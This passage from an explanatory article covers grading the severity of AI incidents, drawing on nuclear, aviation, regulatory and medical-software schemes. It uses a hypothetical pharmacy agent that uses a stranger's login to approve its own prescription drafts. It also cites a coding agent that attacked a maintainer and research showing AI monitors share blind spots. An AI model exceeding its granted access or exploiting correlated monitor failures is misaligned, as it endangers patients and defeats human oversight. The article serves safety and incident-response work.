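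The top level is empty even though the set includes crashes that killed people, among them a Tesla crash in 2016 and an Uber crash in Arizona in 2018. The weights were attached to a rating of each incident's impact on national security, and a road death has little such impact. Abraham and colleagues say this makes the rating a poor stand-in for physical harm. The bunching therefore comes partly from using the wrong rating, and it doesn't prove that harm scales in general cannot separate incidents.

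The choice of level also has a large effect on weighted totals. The 75 incidents add up to 180 points. Moving those two fatal crashes to "severe" would raise the total to about 275, with more than a third of it coming from the two crashes. The MIT scale puts a single death at level 3, and using the weight for that level would bring the total to only about 195. Abraham and colleagues found no trend in the unweighted monthly count and a slight rise in the weighted one, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.078). Regrading a few crashes could easily change a result that close.

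### What a harm grade can and cannot tell

The main advantage of grading by harm is that the grader doesn't need a theory of what went wrong inside the model. A hospital can count the injured, and a bank can add up its losses. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* notes that tangible harm is easier to detect than intangible harm and gives more consistent data. Deaths and financial losses also mean the same thing at every company, so a regulator can compare an incident involving a chatbot with one involving a warehouse robot. A company that wants a lower grade has to dispute the measured harm rather than the grader's opinion.

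But the number may be incomplete when the engineer needs it. Eleven of the agent's drafts went out on Saturday, and if one of them was wrong after all, the patient might not fall ill until Wednesday. An early harm grade should therefore be recorded on the form as a minimum.

A more serious problem is that the grade depends on luck. If the pharmacy robot had had no dose limit on file for that drug, the agent could have killed a patient using the same login, and the grade would have gone from 1 to 3 even though nothing about the agent was different. A company that learns only from high-grade incidents would investigate the grade 3 incident thoroughly but give the grade 1 incident little attention.

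For the same reason, a near miss gets the lowest possible grade. On the tracker's scale, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. An older set of definitions in the AI Incident Database, also from CSET, counted harm that "nearly occurred", so an event in which a small number of people were almost killed was "severe". Those definitions would cover Saturday night, but the grader would still have to judge how close the event came to causing harm, as with the US agencies' definition of a near miss. Counting the safeguards that were left is one way to try to measure this.

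The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the tracker, which rates incidents one at a time, also misses harm that builds up over many events, such as the loss of jobs. Grouping related events helps only if somebody reports them, and probably nobody would report a single dose that was slightly too weak.

The same act can harm some people much more than others. A chatbot that plays along with a delusion may amuse one user but lead to another being hospitalized. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, point out that developers already try to estimate users' ages and detect signs of a mental health crisis, but that this information is not used to grade severity. They propose raising the grade when the people affected are especially vulnerable.

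### Eight decisions in a row

Gomez and colleagues also built a procedure that keeps the harm scale but puts other questions around it. It is meant for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They started from 27 possible considerations, taken from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and kept eight. The grader works through them in order:

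1. Did an AI system contribute to the event? If not, the case is closed.
2. Is the event outside the agreed scope, as military uses might be? If so, the case is also closed.
3. Did a model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal the weights of a dangerous model, or did a system evade its developer's control? Any of these means immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm.
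4. Does the event belong to a pattern? If so, the grader assesses the related events together.
5. What kind of harm was it, and how severe on a five-level scale? Level 4 is enough for escalation.
6. If the harm is below that, is it spreading across borders in a way that countries need to contain together?
7. Is there irreversible harm with consequences beyond the country where it happened?
8. If there was no harm, did the event reveal a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share? If so, they get an alert.

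The possible results are escalation, an alert or no action. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado justify the third step by saying that the time to intervene is short and no single organisation can see the whole path from the event to the harm. For example, a developer can discover that someone has copied its model, but it can't see what the thief does with the copy.

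The Saturday night incident at the pharmacy would reach the last step. It caused no harm, but other pharmacy chains may rent the same agent and also keep logins in shared folders, so a grader could reasonably send an alert about it even though a pure harm scale puts it at level 1.

Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten documented cases. Five came out as escalations:

- the espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding agent
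- the sexualised images that users made with xAI's Grok without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour
- psychological harm from chatbots, after OpenAI disclosed that some 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of a risk of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking
- a Russian campaign of machine-written fake news
- a Russian network of websites that planted disinformation in the training data of chatbots

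Two cases led to alerts. In one, researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database containing about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The remaining three cases needed no action: an alleged ricin plot in India, the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

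The team also varied details of each case, such as the number of countries affected or what data the developer had, to find where the result would change. These trials exposed weaknesses in the rules developers must currently follow. A rule that applies only once harm is confirmed will cover stolen weights too late, and one that applies to each event separately will not cover the Grok images. It is also hard to decide under time pressure whether a legal phrase such as "an infringement of fundamental rights" applies, so the team recommends agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance.

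The procedure mostly works when nobody knows the cause. The team left out the intentions of the people involved because graders can rarely establish them early on, and noted that global health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The fourth step looks for a shared "root cause", but a shared model, dataset or adversary is enough, and a grader can often identify one without explaining the behaviour. The first step is more of a problem. In the ricin case, it led to no action because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A case involving a weapon that could kill many people should probably stay open while the cause is not yet known.

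Ten cases cannot show how accurate the procedure is. There was no independent answer to compare the results with, the two Russian cases overlap, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have judged some steps differently. Step four also requires information that a single company rarely has. The Russian fake-news campaign left no signal in any developer's systems, and it took intelligence services, journalists and media auditors to find it.

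### Why graded counts give no rate

The number of level 3 incidents a database records each year cannot show whether AI is getting more or less dangerous. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or twice as many systems may be in use. To tell these apart, one has to divide the harms by the number of occasions on which harm could have happened.

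If the pharmacy chain has one unauthorised approval a month with 300 shops and two a month after growing to 600, the count has doubled but the rate per shop is the same. Grading the incidents doesn't change this, because two level 3 incidents a month in 600 shops is the same rate as one a month in 300.

Autonomous vehicles are the exception, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents over four years from the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million miles and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count stayed flat while the rate per mile fell slightly, which would be consistent with cars getting safer as they drove more. But the decline was small enough to be chance, and the mileage covered only California, although the incidents came from several states.

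The same study, co-written by AI Incident Database founder McGregor, shows that press-based counts can differ widely from what happened on the road. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its reported collisions in California fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the database, autonomous-vehicle incidents rose in the months after the suspension because the press was paying attention. The researchers used each source separately to classify every month by how common incidents were and how fast they were growing. The two sets of labels agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.062).

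For most other uses of AI, nobody collects the denominator needed to calculate an incident rate. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the popularity of eight face-swapping programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month between February and September 2025, more than in any other period they studied, but the rate relative to this estimate was close to its historical average. They leave open whether the risk had really fallen back or the denominator had just grown faster than the number of recorded incidents.

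In medicine, it is hard to choose what to count. Santoro, who advised the project behind that study, lists three options: every output of a model, every decision a clinician makes with a model's advice, and every patient visit in which a model was running. Each gives a different rate for the same injuries. The pharmacy chain has the same choice. If each shop's agent drafts 200 prescriptions a night, one incident in a 30-day month is one in 9,000 nightly runs or one in 1.8 million drafts. Both rates are correct, but the chain can calculate them only if it has also counted the nights when nothing went wrong.

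## Grading by the safeguards that were left

A harm grade doesn't show how close Saturday night's incident came to killing a patient. To show that, a grade has to measure the safeguards left between the incident and its credible worst outcome. An incident that hurt nobody is then serious if the last safeguard stopped it, and minor if several more remained. The nuclear industry has graded events partly this way since 1990, and airlines since about 2010.

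### How the odds change as safeguards fail

Suppose three safeguards stand between a wrong draft and a patient, and each fails one time in ten, independently of the others. Of 1,000 wrong drafts, the first safeguard stops about 900, the second 90 and the third nine, so one reaches a patient. If the engineer finds a draft that got past two safeguards, the chance that it would have reached a patient is one in ten, a hundred times higher than when the agent wrote it.

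In general, if the safeguards fail with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the chance of disaster at the start is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Once the first k have failed, the chance is pₖ₊₁ × … × pₙ. The failed safeguards and the reasons they failed are no longer part of the calculation. The engineer can therefore judge the remaining safeguards without knowing why the agent used the login. She only has to find out what the robot would have done with the other drafts.

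She is estimating how likely a death was once this agent had misused a login, not how often an agent will misuse one, which she left out of the grade earlier. In its training slides on event grading, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, likewise tells graders to consider only the remaining barriers, not the probability of the event itself.

The multiplication works only if the safeguards are independent, which is often doubtful in software. If whatever defeated the first two would also defeat the third, the chance of disaster could be close to one instead of one in ten. The cause can therefore matter even to a grader who is only counting safeguards, though often she only needs to check whether the safeguards share anything, such as a login, a power supply or a source of information.

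### The nuclear event scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event was. It has seven levels, and a level 0 for events without safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". According to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. An event that causes a single death from radiation is a level 4, Three Mile Island was a level 5, and Chernobyl was a level 7.

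The rules are in the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). A grader considers an event in up to three areas, and the highest level in any of them becomes the rating:

- People and the environment: how large a dose people received, or how much radioactive material escaped.
- Barriers and controls inside the facility: for example, whether a reactor core melted, even if the building around it kept everything in.
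- Defence in depth: whether safeguards failed, even if others prevented any harm. (Defence in depth is the engineering practice of using several layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident.)

According to the manual, most events involve failed equipment or procedures and hurt nobody, so without the third area they would all be level 0 and the scale could not separate the worrying ones from the rest.

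The defence-in-depth rules have separate versions for operating reactors, for transport and radiation sources, and for most other facilities, including reactors that are shut down. The last version counts safety layers and is the easiest to adapt to other fields.

The grader starts with the maximum potential consequences, the level that the worst physically possible accident would reach if every relevant safeguard failed. This level depends on how much radioactive material the operation involves and how it could spread, so it is the same for every event of that kind at that facility. For example, an accident at a small research reactor can't exceed level 4, but one at a power reactor can, even when the reactor is shut down. Because the worst case is based on the facility, the nuclear grader doesn't have to guess what might have happened next, as the pharmacy engineer did with the agent.

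Next, the grader counts the safety layers that remain. A layer should fail at most about once in every hundred times it is needed. Two alarms wired through one interlock count as a single layer. Two cooling pumps, each able to do the whole job alone, count as two layers unless both depend on something that has no backup. A detector counts only if trained staff will respond to it in time, and surveillance counts only if someone can act on what it shows.

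The one-in-a-hundred standard matters because seeing a safeguard hold once is weak evidence that it is reliable. Even one that fails half the time has a 50% chance of holding in any given incident, so the grader has to look at how reliable it is in general.

A table then gives the basic rating:

| Safety layers remaining | Worst case is level 5 to 7 | Worst case is level 3 or 4 | Worst case is level 1 or 2 |
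|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An event rated on defence in depth alone cannot score above level 3, however close it came to catastrophe. The table also gives the same rating whether one layer was left or none, so an event that was harmless only by luck can score no higher than one that a working safeguard stopped.

The table isn't used for an event that the designers expected during the life of the facility if every safeguard against it was ready and worked. The basic rating is then 0. In one of the manual's examples, pressure rose in a vessel at a reprocessing plant, the process shut down as designed, and the rating was 0 although the worst case there was level 5 to 7. A company that blocks a hundred out-of-bounds actions a day could use a similar rule to keep routine cases out of its severity grades.

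### An open door and a closed valve

In one of the manual's examples, operators at a nuclear facility moved a container of highly radioactive waste into a shielded room while its shield doors were still open after maintenance. A key exchange system, interlocks linked to radiation detectors, and programmable controllers should all have prevented this, but all failed. The staff quickly noticed and closed the doors, and nobody received any extra radiation.

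The event caused no harm, so it gets no rating in the first area. The worst case was a fatal dose, which would be level 4, so the event goes in the middle column. By the manual's count, one safety layer remained, the permit procedure for entering the room, which required everyone to wear a dosimeter with an alarm. One remaining layer in the middle column gives level 2, the highest rating that defence in depth allows for this kind of operation.

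The manual also describes much of the cause, including a badly programmed controller and poorly assessed design changes. None of this affects the rating. Poor management can raise a rating, but this one was already at its maximum.

The Saturday night incident at the pharmacy would fall in the same cell of the table if the worst case is one death and the robot's dose limit is the only layer left. The engineer would have to check that the dose limit meets the one-in-a-hundred standard and decide whether the "facility" is one shop or all 300.

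Two other examples show more clearly how little the cause affects the rating. In both, faulty pressure sensors closed the valves on the cooling system of a shut-down reactor, an alarm went off, and staff reopened the valves before the temperature passed its limits. The manual rates the first event at level 0 and the second at level 3.

The two cases differ in how much time the staff had. In the first, the reactor had been off for a week and sat under a large volume of water, so it would have taken ten hours to reach the operating limits. That left time to repair the cooling system or add water in several ways, and the manual treats such a long delay as a highly reliable layer in itself. In the second, the reactor had only just shut down and would have reached unacceptable temperatures in about an hour. The only layer left was the cooling line with the two closed valves, and if either had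 jammed, there would have been no time to repair it. Investigating the sensors would have explained both events equally well, but it could not have shown which was more serious.

### When a shared cause raises the rating

After finding the basic rating, the grader can raise it by one level for a common-cause failure, inadequate procedures or a poor safety culture. A common-cause failure counts because the remaining layers may be weaker than they look.

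An example from an operating reactor shows how this works, although its basic rating comes from a different set of tables. An electrical fault cut the plant off from the grid and caused a voltage surge. The surge disabled two of the four backup power units, which prevented two of the four emergency diesel generators from connecting. The remaining cooling was more than sufficient, and staff restored the lost power supplies by hand about 20 minutes later. The basic rating was level 1. Investigators then found that the surge could easily have disabled all four backup units, so the manual raises the rating to level 2. The details match a 2006 event at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, which the manual also lists at level 2.

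To assign level 2, the grader had to know that the four units shared a weakness, which is part of the cause. But the grader could have suspected this on the first day from a diagram showing that all four were exposed to the same voltage.

Under the manual, all the factors together can raise a rating by only one level. The grader must not count the same common cause twice, first by removing a layer and then by adding a level. The final rating can't exceed the maximum for that kind of facility, and it should reach that maximum only if one more failure would have caused an accident.

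Safety culture is harder to judge quickly. The manual lists some signs, such as staff breaking a procedure without approval, or the same event happening twice because nobody learned from the first. It tells graders to make an immediate judgement where they can and to leave longer assessments for later. If it is too early to judge, they should publish a provisional rating and revise it after a detailed investigation. Ratings can change a great deal, as Fukushima's did in 2011.

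The IAEA's *The INES Scale* says that countries should not use the scale to decide on emergency action, because such decisions depend on factors it leaves out, including the weather and how quickly people can leave. A pharmacy chain that used a layer count to decide whom to wake would be using it for a purpose its designers did not intend. That may still be reasonable, because the count is quick and the chain has nothing better. But the engineer would also need to ask whether the event is still going on, because a level 1 that is spreading may need more urgent action than a level 2 that ended an hour ago.

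### Two questions in aviation

Airlines receive many reports of events that ended well, and they need to sort them quickly. The Event Risk Classification does this with two questions. It belongs to a method called ARMS, which, according to Nisula (2015), appeared in 2010 and was mainly for airlines. The questions are:

1. If the event had turned into an accident, how bad would the most credible accident have been?
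2. How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

The answers point to a cell in a four-by-four matrix. The original version gives each cell an index value:

| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (aircraft lost, or three or more deaths) | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major (one or two deaths, several serious injuries, or major damage) | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
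| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an airliner with weak brakes stops a few metres before the end of the runway with some blown tyres. A harm scale would record only the blown tyres. Under the aviation method, the most credible accident is a major one, in which the aircraft runs off the end and a couple of people die. Very little runway was left to prevent that, so the barriers were minimal and the index is 100, regardless of why the brakes were weak.

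ICAO (2024) compares the method to a classic risk matrix of severity and likelihood, with the effectiveness of the remaining barriers in place of likelihood. This removes the need to choose which likelihood to enter. Someone grading the runway event on the classic matrix might enter the likelihood of blown tyres, of an overrun or of a crash with no survivors, and each would give a different result.

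The grader also has to use the most credible outcome rather than the worst one. A fire that kills everyone on board is possible after an overrun, and using that outcome would have given an index of 500. Grimsey, an aviation safety consultant, warns that if graders used the worst credible outcome, every event would end up in the top row and the matrix would no longer separate more severe events from less severe ones. AI companies could easily have the same problem, since people can imagine almost any failure of a capable agent leading to a catastrophe.

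ICAO concedes that judging the barriers is still somewhat subjective, and says graders do better when they know which barriers a typical scenario has. Grimsey similarly says the second question is hard to answer in an organisation that has never thought about its safety in terms of barriers. A company would therefore have to list its safeguards before an event, because an engineer can't reliably draw up the list in the middle of the night.

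### The European scheme

Since January 2021, aviation authorities in the European Union have had to use a more detailed version of the same idea, the European Risk Classification Scheme. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the scheme, which grades an event by the worst likely accident it might have led to and how close it came to that accident, not by what happened.

The first part of the score is a letter. The grader picks the most likely type of accident, such as a mid-air collision, and then chooses a range for the possible deaths, mainly from the size of the aircraft. More than 100 possible deaths gives X, 20 to 100 gives S, two to 19 gives M and one gives I. An accident without deaths gives E, and an event that could not have led to an accident gives A. An airliner with more than 100 seats gets an X even when it is nearly empty, because the grader counts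 potential passengers.

The second part is a number from 0 to 9, which comes from eight barriers in a fixed order:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4. People noticing a hazard and acting on it | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems, and action on their warnings | 3 |
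| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
| 7. Protections that limit the outcome, including "providence" | 1 |
| 8. Low energy (only for ground damage, runway excursions and injuries) | 1 |

The grader finds the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that would still have worked. Earlier barriers don't count, because the event had got past them. A total of 0 means the accident happened. A total of 1 or 2 gives a score of 1, a total of 3 or 4 gives a score of 2, and so on.

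For example, an air traffic controller mistakenly sends two large airliners to the same altitude, and an on-board system warns the crews, who steer apart. The event gets the letter X. It gets three points because the warning system stopped it, and one more because the crews might still have seen each other and turned away at the last moment. Four points make a score of 2, so the result is X2.

The regulation marks each result red for high risk, yellow for elevated risk or green for low risk. It also gives each result a number so that authorities can add up the risk of many events. X2 is red and has a value of 10,000. If the grader had also assumed one point for providence (luck), the total would have been five and the result X3, which is yellow and has a value of 1,000.

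Each step in the score changes the value tenfold, so the scheme in effect treats every two points of weight as a safeguard that fails one time in ten. The regulation doesn't explain how its drafters chose the weights. The values are convenient for adding up events but less precise than they look.

The scheme lets a grader finish a grade even when half the facts are missing. She marks each relevant barrier as having failed or remained, and notes whether this is known or only assumed. However, an assumed barrier adds as many points as a known one, and the final score doesn't show how much of it was assumed. A company that borrowed the method would do better to treat a barrier as failed until somebody has checked it, and to report the number of assumptions next to the grade.

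### Should a near-disaster outrank a death?

The nuclear and European aviation schemes differ in how they rank a narrow escape against actual harm. On the nuclear scale, a reactor that came within one failure of a level 7 accident gets at most a level 3, while a single death from radiation gets a level 4. In the aviation scheme, if only a last-moment turn kept two large airliners from colliding, the event would be an X1, with a value of 100,000. An accident that killed one person, where one death was the worst likely outcome, would be an I0, with a value of 10,000.

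The difference fits the two scales' purposes. The nuclear scale is meant for telling the public what happened, and people would find it strange if an event that hurt nobody ranked above a death. The aviation scheme helps authorities judge where the next disaster might come from and what to fix first. An AI developer that uses its grades to assign engineers has more reason to follow aviation, while a regulator that publishes grades might prefer the nuclear scale's ranking. A company that wants one scale for both purposes should at least record the harm and the remaining safeguards separately, so that a narrow escape is still visible when the harm grade is low.

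### Grading a weakness before anything has happened

When a test or inspection finds a weakness, there may be no event from which to start counting the remaining safeguards. Under the nuclear manual, the grader then assumes that the weakness caused a failure, rates that imagined event, and lowers the rating according to how likely the failure was. In one example, a plant found a tiny leak in a pipe that supplies emergency cooling water. A complete break would have rated level 2 at most, and because the pipe had only leaked, the rating fell to level 1. The other emergency cooling pipes had similar but smaller defects and might have failed for the same reason, so the rating went back up to level 2. The manual leaves the size of the reduction to the grader's judgement.

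The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses calculated probabilities instead. Its inspectors look for shortcomings in how a company runs its reactors, and the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives each significant finding a colour. For findings that analysts can quantify, the colour depends on how much the problem increased the expected frequency of core damage, which means serious damage to the reactor's fuel:

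| Colour | Added core damage frequency, per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

For a large early release of radioactive material, which could harm people outside the plant, the thresholds are ten times stricter.

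Suppose a reactor normally has a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year, and a broken backup pump raises it to 10 in 100,000 while the pump is out of service. The increase is 8 in 100,000 per year. If the pump was broken for a whole year, the finding is yellow. If it was broken for about 36 days, the added risk is a tenth as large and the finding is white. If it was broken for three days, the finding is green. The colour therefore depends on how long the fault lasted, including the time needed for repairs.

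The grader measures every finding of this type against the same bad outcome, so only the frequency varies. In the terms used earlier, the colour grades risk rather than severity. Some estimate of likelihood is hard to avoid, because although the grader can start from the safeguards that have already failed after an incident, with a finding she has to estimate how often the weakness would have an effect.

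An early edition of the NRC's guidance (NRC, 2000) distinguished the significance of an event from that of a finding. An event's significance is the chance that the core could have been damaged at that moment, given the known conditions. A finding's significance is the increase in core damage frequency across all the events that could set off an accident. The pharmacy engineer has an event and can ask how close the patient came to dying. The vendor whose agent used a planted login in three of fifty test runs has a finding, so it would need to ask how many more overdoses a year that weakness would let reach patients.

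A finding can be serious even when it caused no harm. In one letter to a plant operator, the NRC said that a loss of cooling during a shutdown had no actual safety consequence, because operators restored cooling well before the water could boil. The NRC still gave the finding a preliminary grade above green. At the time, no automatic system was available to inject water, and the reactor's containment was not functional.

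### How much of the cause the NRC needs

The NRC considers cause only to a limited extent. It grades a company's shortcoming rather than the broken part, so inspectors have to identify the shortcoming that led directly to the problem. If a pump fails, for example, inspectors might find that the company never wrote a proper maintenance procedure for it. The NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) requires only a reasonable judgement by the staff, not a rigorous root-cause evaluation, so inspectors don't have to establish why the company never wrote the procedure.

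Under this rule, a dangerous condition gets no colour if the company did nothing wrong. A hidden design flaw that nobody could reasonably have found goes to other NRC programmes, even if it greatly raises the risk of core damage. AI developers should probably not copy this part of the process, because testers often find dangerous behaviour that no employee could have predicted. If a grade required fault, many of the most important findings would go ungraded.

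The process is also slow. An inspector first works through a set of screening questions, which settle many minor cases. If a finding might be above green, a review panel considers a preliminary grade, and the company can reply in writing or at a public meeting before the NRC makes a final decision. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. To meet that deadline, it relies on the "best available information", meaning whatever is accessible and ready to use at the time of the review. If the company can't supply better data within a reasonable period, the panel decides without it.

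The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* lists objectivity, openness to scrutiny, repeatability and timeliness among the aims of the process. The NRC can pursue the first three because it has detailed risk models of individual plants, so two analysts who disagree about a finding's colour can look for the number they disagree on. Counting layers of safeguards is much quicker, but two graders who disagree about whether an alarm is a real safeguard may have only their own judgement to go on.

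## Where these methods fit software and where they fail

The nuclear and aviation methods depend on the grader knowing roughly how reliable the remaining safeguards are. A reactor operator can look up decades of records on pumps and valves, but the pharmacy engineer has no comparable records for an agent that its vendor updated last month. Some methods from other industries still work without such records, and the best example comes from medical software.

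### Assume that the software fails

IEC 62304 is the international standard for software in medical devices. The International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015. It sorts software into three classes, which determine how much design, testing and documentation the manufacturer has to do. LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, summarises them like this:

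- Class A: the software can't harm anyone's health.
- Class B: it could injure someone, but not seriously.
- Class C: it could kill or seriously injure someone.

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) based the classes on risk, and LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* reproduces the decision tree that came with it. Every program starts in class C. It moves to class A if its failure couldn't create a hazardous situation, or if the manufacturer finds that safeguards outside the software reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Otherwise, it is placed in class B or C according to the worst harm that is still possible.

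The manufacturer never estimates how often the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, quotes the rule: "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." Manufacturers assume this to choose a class, and it doesn't mean that the program will fail every time. The institute complains that manufacturers tend to overlook the sentence in the standard that explains this.

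The assumption suits software because programs don't wear out. An engineer can estimate how often pumps fail by watching a thousand of them for a year and counting the breakdowns. But a programming mistake causes a failure whenever, and only when, the wrong input arrives, so the failure rate depends on how often that input arrives, which nobody knows in advance. Under the rule, the manufacturer can skip that question and focus on the safeguards outside the software, which are often easier to test.

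The pharmacy engineer could apply the rule to Saturday night's incident. She would assume that the agent will approve its own drafts again and that some of them will be dangerous. The agent's training and written instructions are part of the software, so she would not count them as safeguards. She would count the robot's dose limit because it is outside the agent. The limit would stop another tenfold overdose, but not a normal dose of penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. The agent would therefore stay in class C, and she would learn that she also needs a safeguard against wrong drugs.

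The rule still requires some guesswork about probability, because the manufacturer has to judge whether the risk is acceptable after accounting for safeguards outside the software. The Johner Institute calls the 2015 wording of that question "almost absurd" because, applied as written, it would allow only class A software. In a draft of the next edition, the question is whether the hazardous situation *can* lead to unacceptable risk. According to the institute, this wording counts probability twice, in "risk" and in "can".

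The component with the highest class sets the class of the whole system, as the Johner Institute explains, so adding a low-risk function such as printing labels doesn't lower the class of an agent that approves prescriptions. Before 2015, according to LDRA, manufacturers could lower a class only by adding hardware safeguards outside the software. That restriction was strict, but a second AI model used as a safeguard may well share the first model's mistakes, which a mechanical stop is unlikely to do.

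### Two filters with the same blind spot

Suppose the agent's vendor puts one filter on the requests to its model and another on the answers, and each filter misses 5% of harmful cases. If their misses are unrelated, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmful cases, or 25 in 10,000, will get past both.

But the vendor may have trained both filters on the same examples, in which case an unusual phrasing could get past both. A failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason is a common-cause failure. Reliability engineers often describe it with a number called the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a safeguard's failures that its partner shares. If each safeguard fails with a small probability Q, then approximately:

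P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The term βQ covers shared failures, and the squared term covers cases where both filters fail for separate reasons. If a fifth of the misses are shared, the result is 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.01 + 0.0016, or 1.16%. Both filters would then miss 116 of every 10,000 harmful cases, compared with 25 if they failed independently.

| Share of misses in common (β) | Both filters miss | Output filter misses something the input filter missed |
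|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 5% |
| A fifth | 1.16% | 23% |
| Half | 2.56% | 51% |
| All | 5% | 100% |

The last column matters most after an incident. When a harmful request has got past the input filter, the grader wants to know how much protection the output filter still gave. The output filter's record on its own suggests that it would miss one such request in 20, but if the two filters share a fifth of their misses, it would miss almost one in four.

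More filters of the same kind hardly help. A third filter that shared the same fifth of its misses would lower the joint miss rate from 1.16% to about 1.01%, and adding more could never lower it below 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

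Dung and Mai also compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which they could fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, so it can't supply a value of β for the vendor's filters.

### How alike the mistakes of different models are

The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from a 1986 software engineering experiment. Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defence program without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. This weakened the case for running several versions of a program and letting them vote, a popular idea at the time.

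Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI-generated programs. They used combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, kept the 48 that passed a screening test, and ran each on the same million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

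Changing the vendor or the programming language often made no difference. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 158 pairs of programs from different coding tools. In 87 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical error. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

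Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average group of three deciding by majority. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and voting easily corrects for a single bad program. It did much less about the shared error, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. If the pharmacy chain added two more monitors and let them vote, it could likewise expect good protection against one badly built monitor, but little against a trick that fools most of them.

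Tests of general knowledge show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Choosing a monitor from a different company may therefore add much less diversity than the buyer expects.

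*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

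These studies mostly used models that have since been replaced, and none of their tasks involved catching a misbehaving agent. They are good evidence against assuming independence, but they don't show how often a particular monitor will miss a particular agent's misbehavior.

Having the agent check its own work is probably worse than using another model. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same errors when they came from outside. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. A separate copy of the same model might therefore do better, because it would receive the agent's work as outside text, but it would still have learned from the same data.

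### One mistake in every shop

If a valve sticks in one reactor, the valves in other reactors usually still work. But the agents in the chain's 300 shops are copies of one model, so if a certain kind of folder leads one agent to use a stranger's login, the same kind of folder may do so in every shop. Likewise, running two copies of one monitor on separate servers protects against a power cut that stops only one of them, but not against an instruction that both misread.

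The grader should therefore count identical copies as one layer, unless the failure she is worried about is a hardware fault. When choosing the credible worst outcome, she should also consider what would happen if all 300 agents met the same conditions on the same night. If the chain's head office had copied the shared folder to every shop, there could have been 300 wrong doses instead of one.

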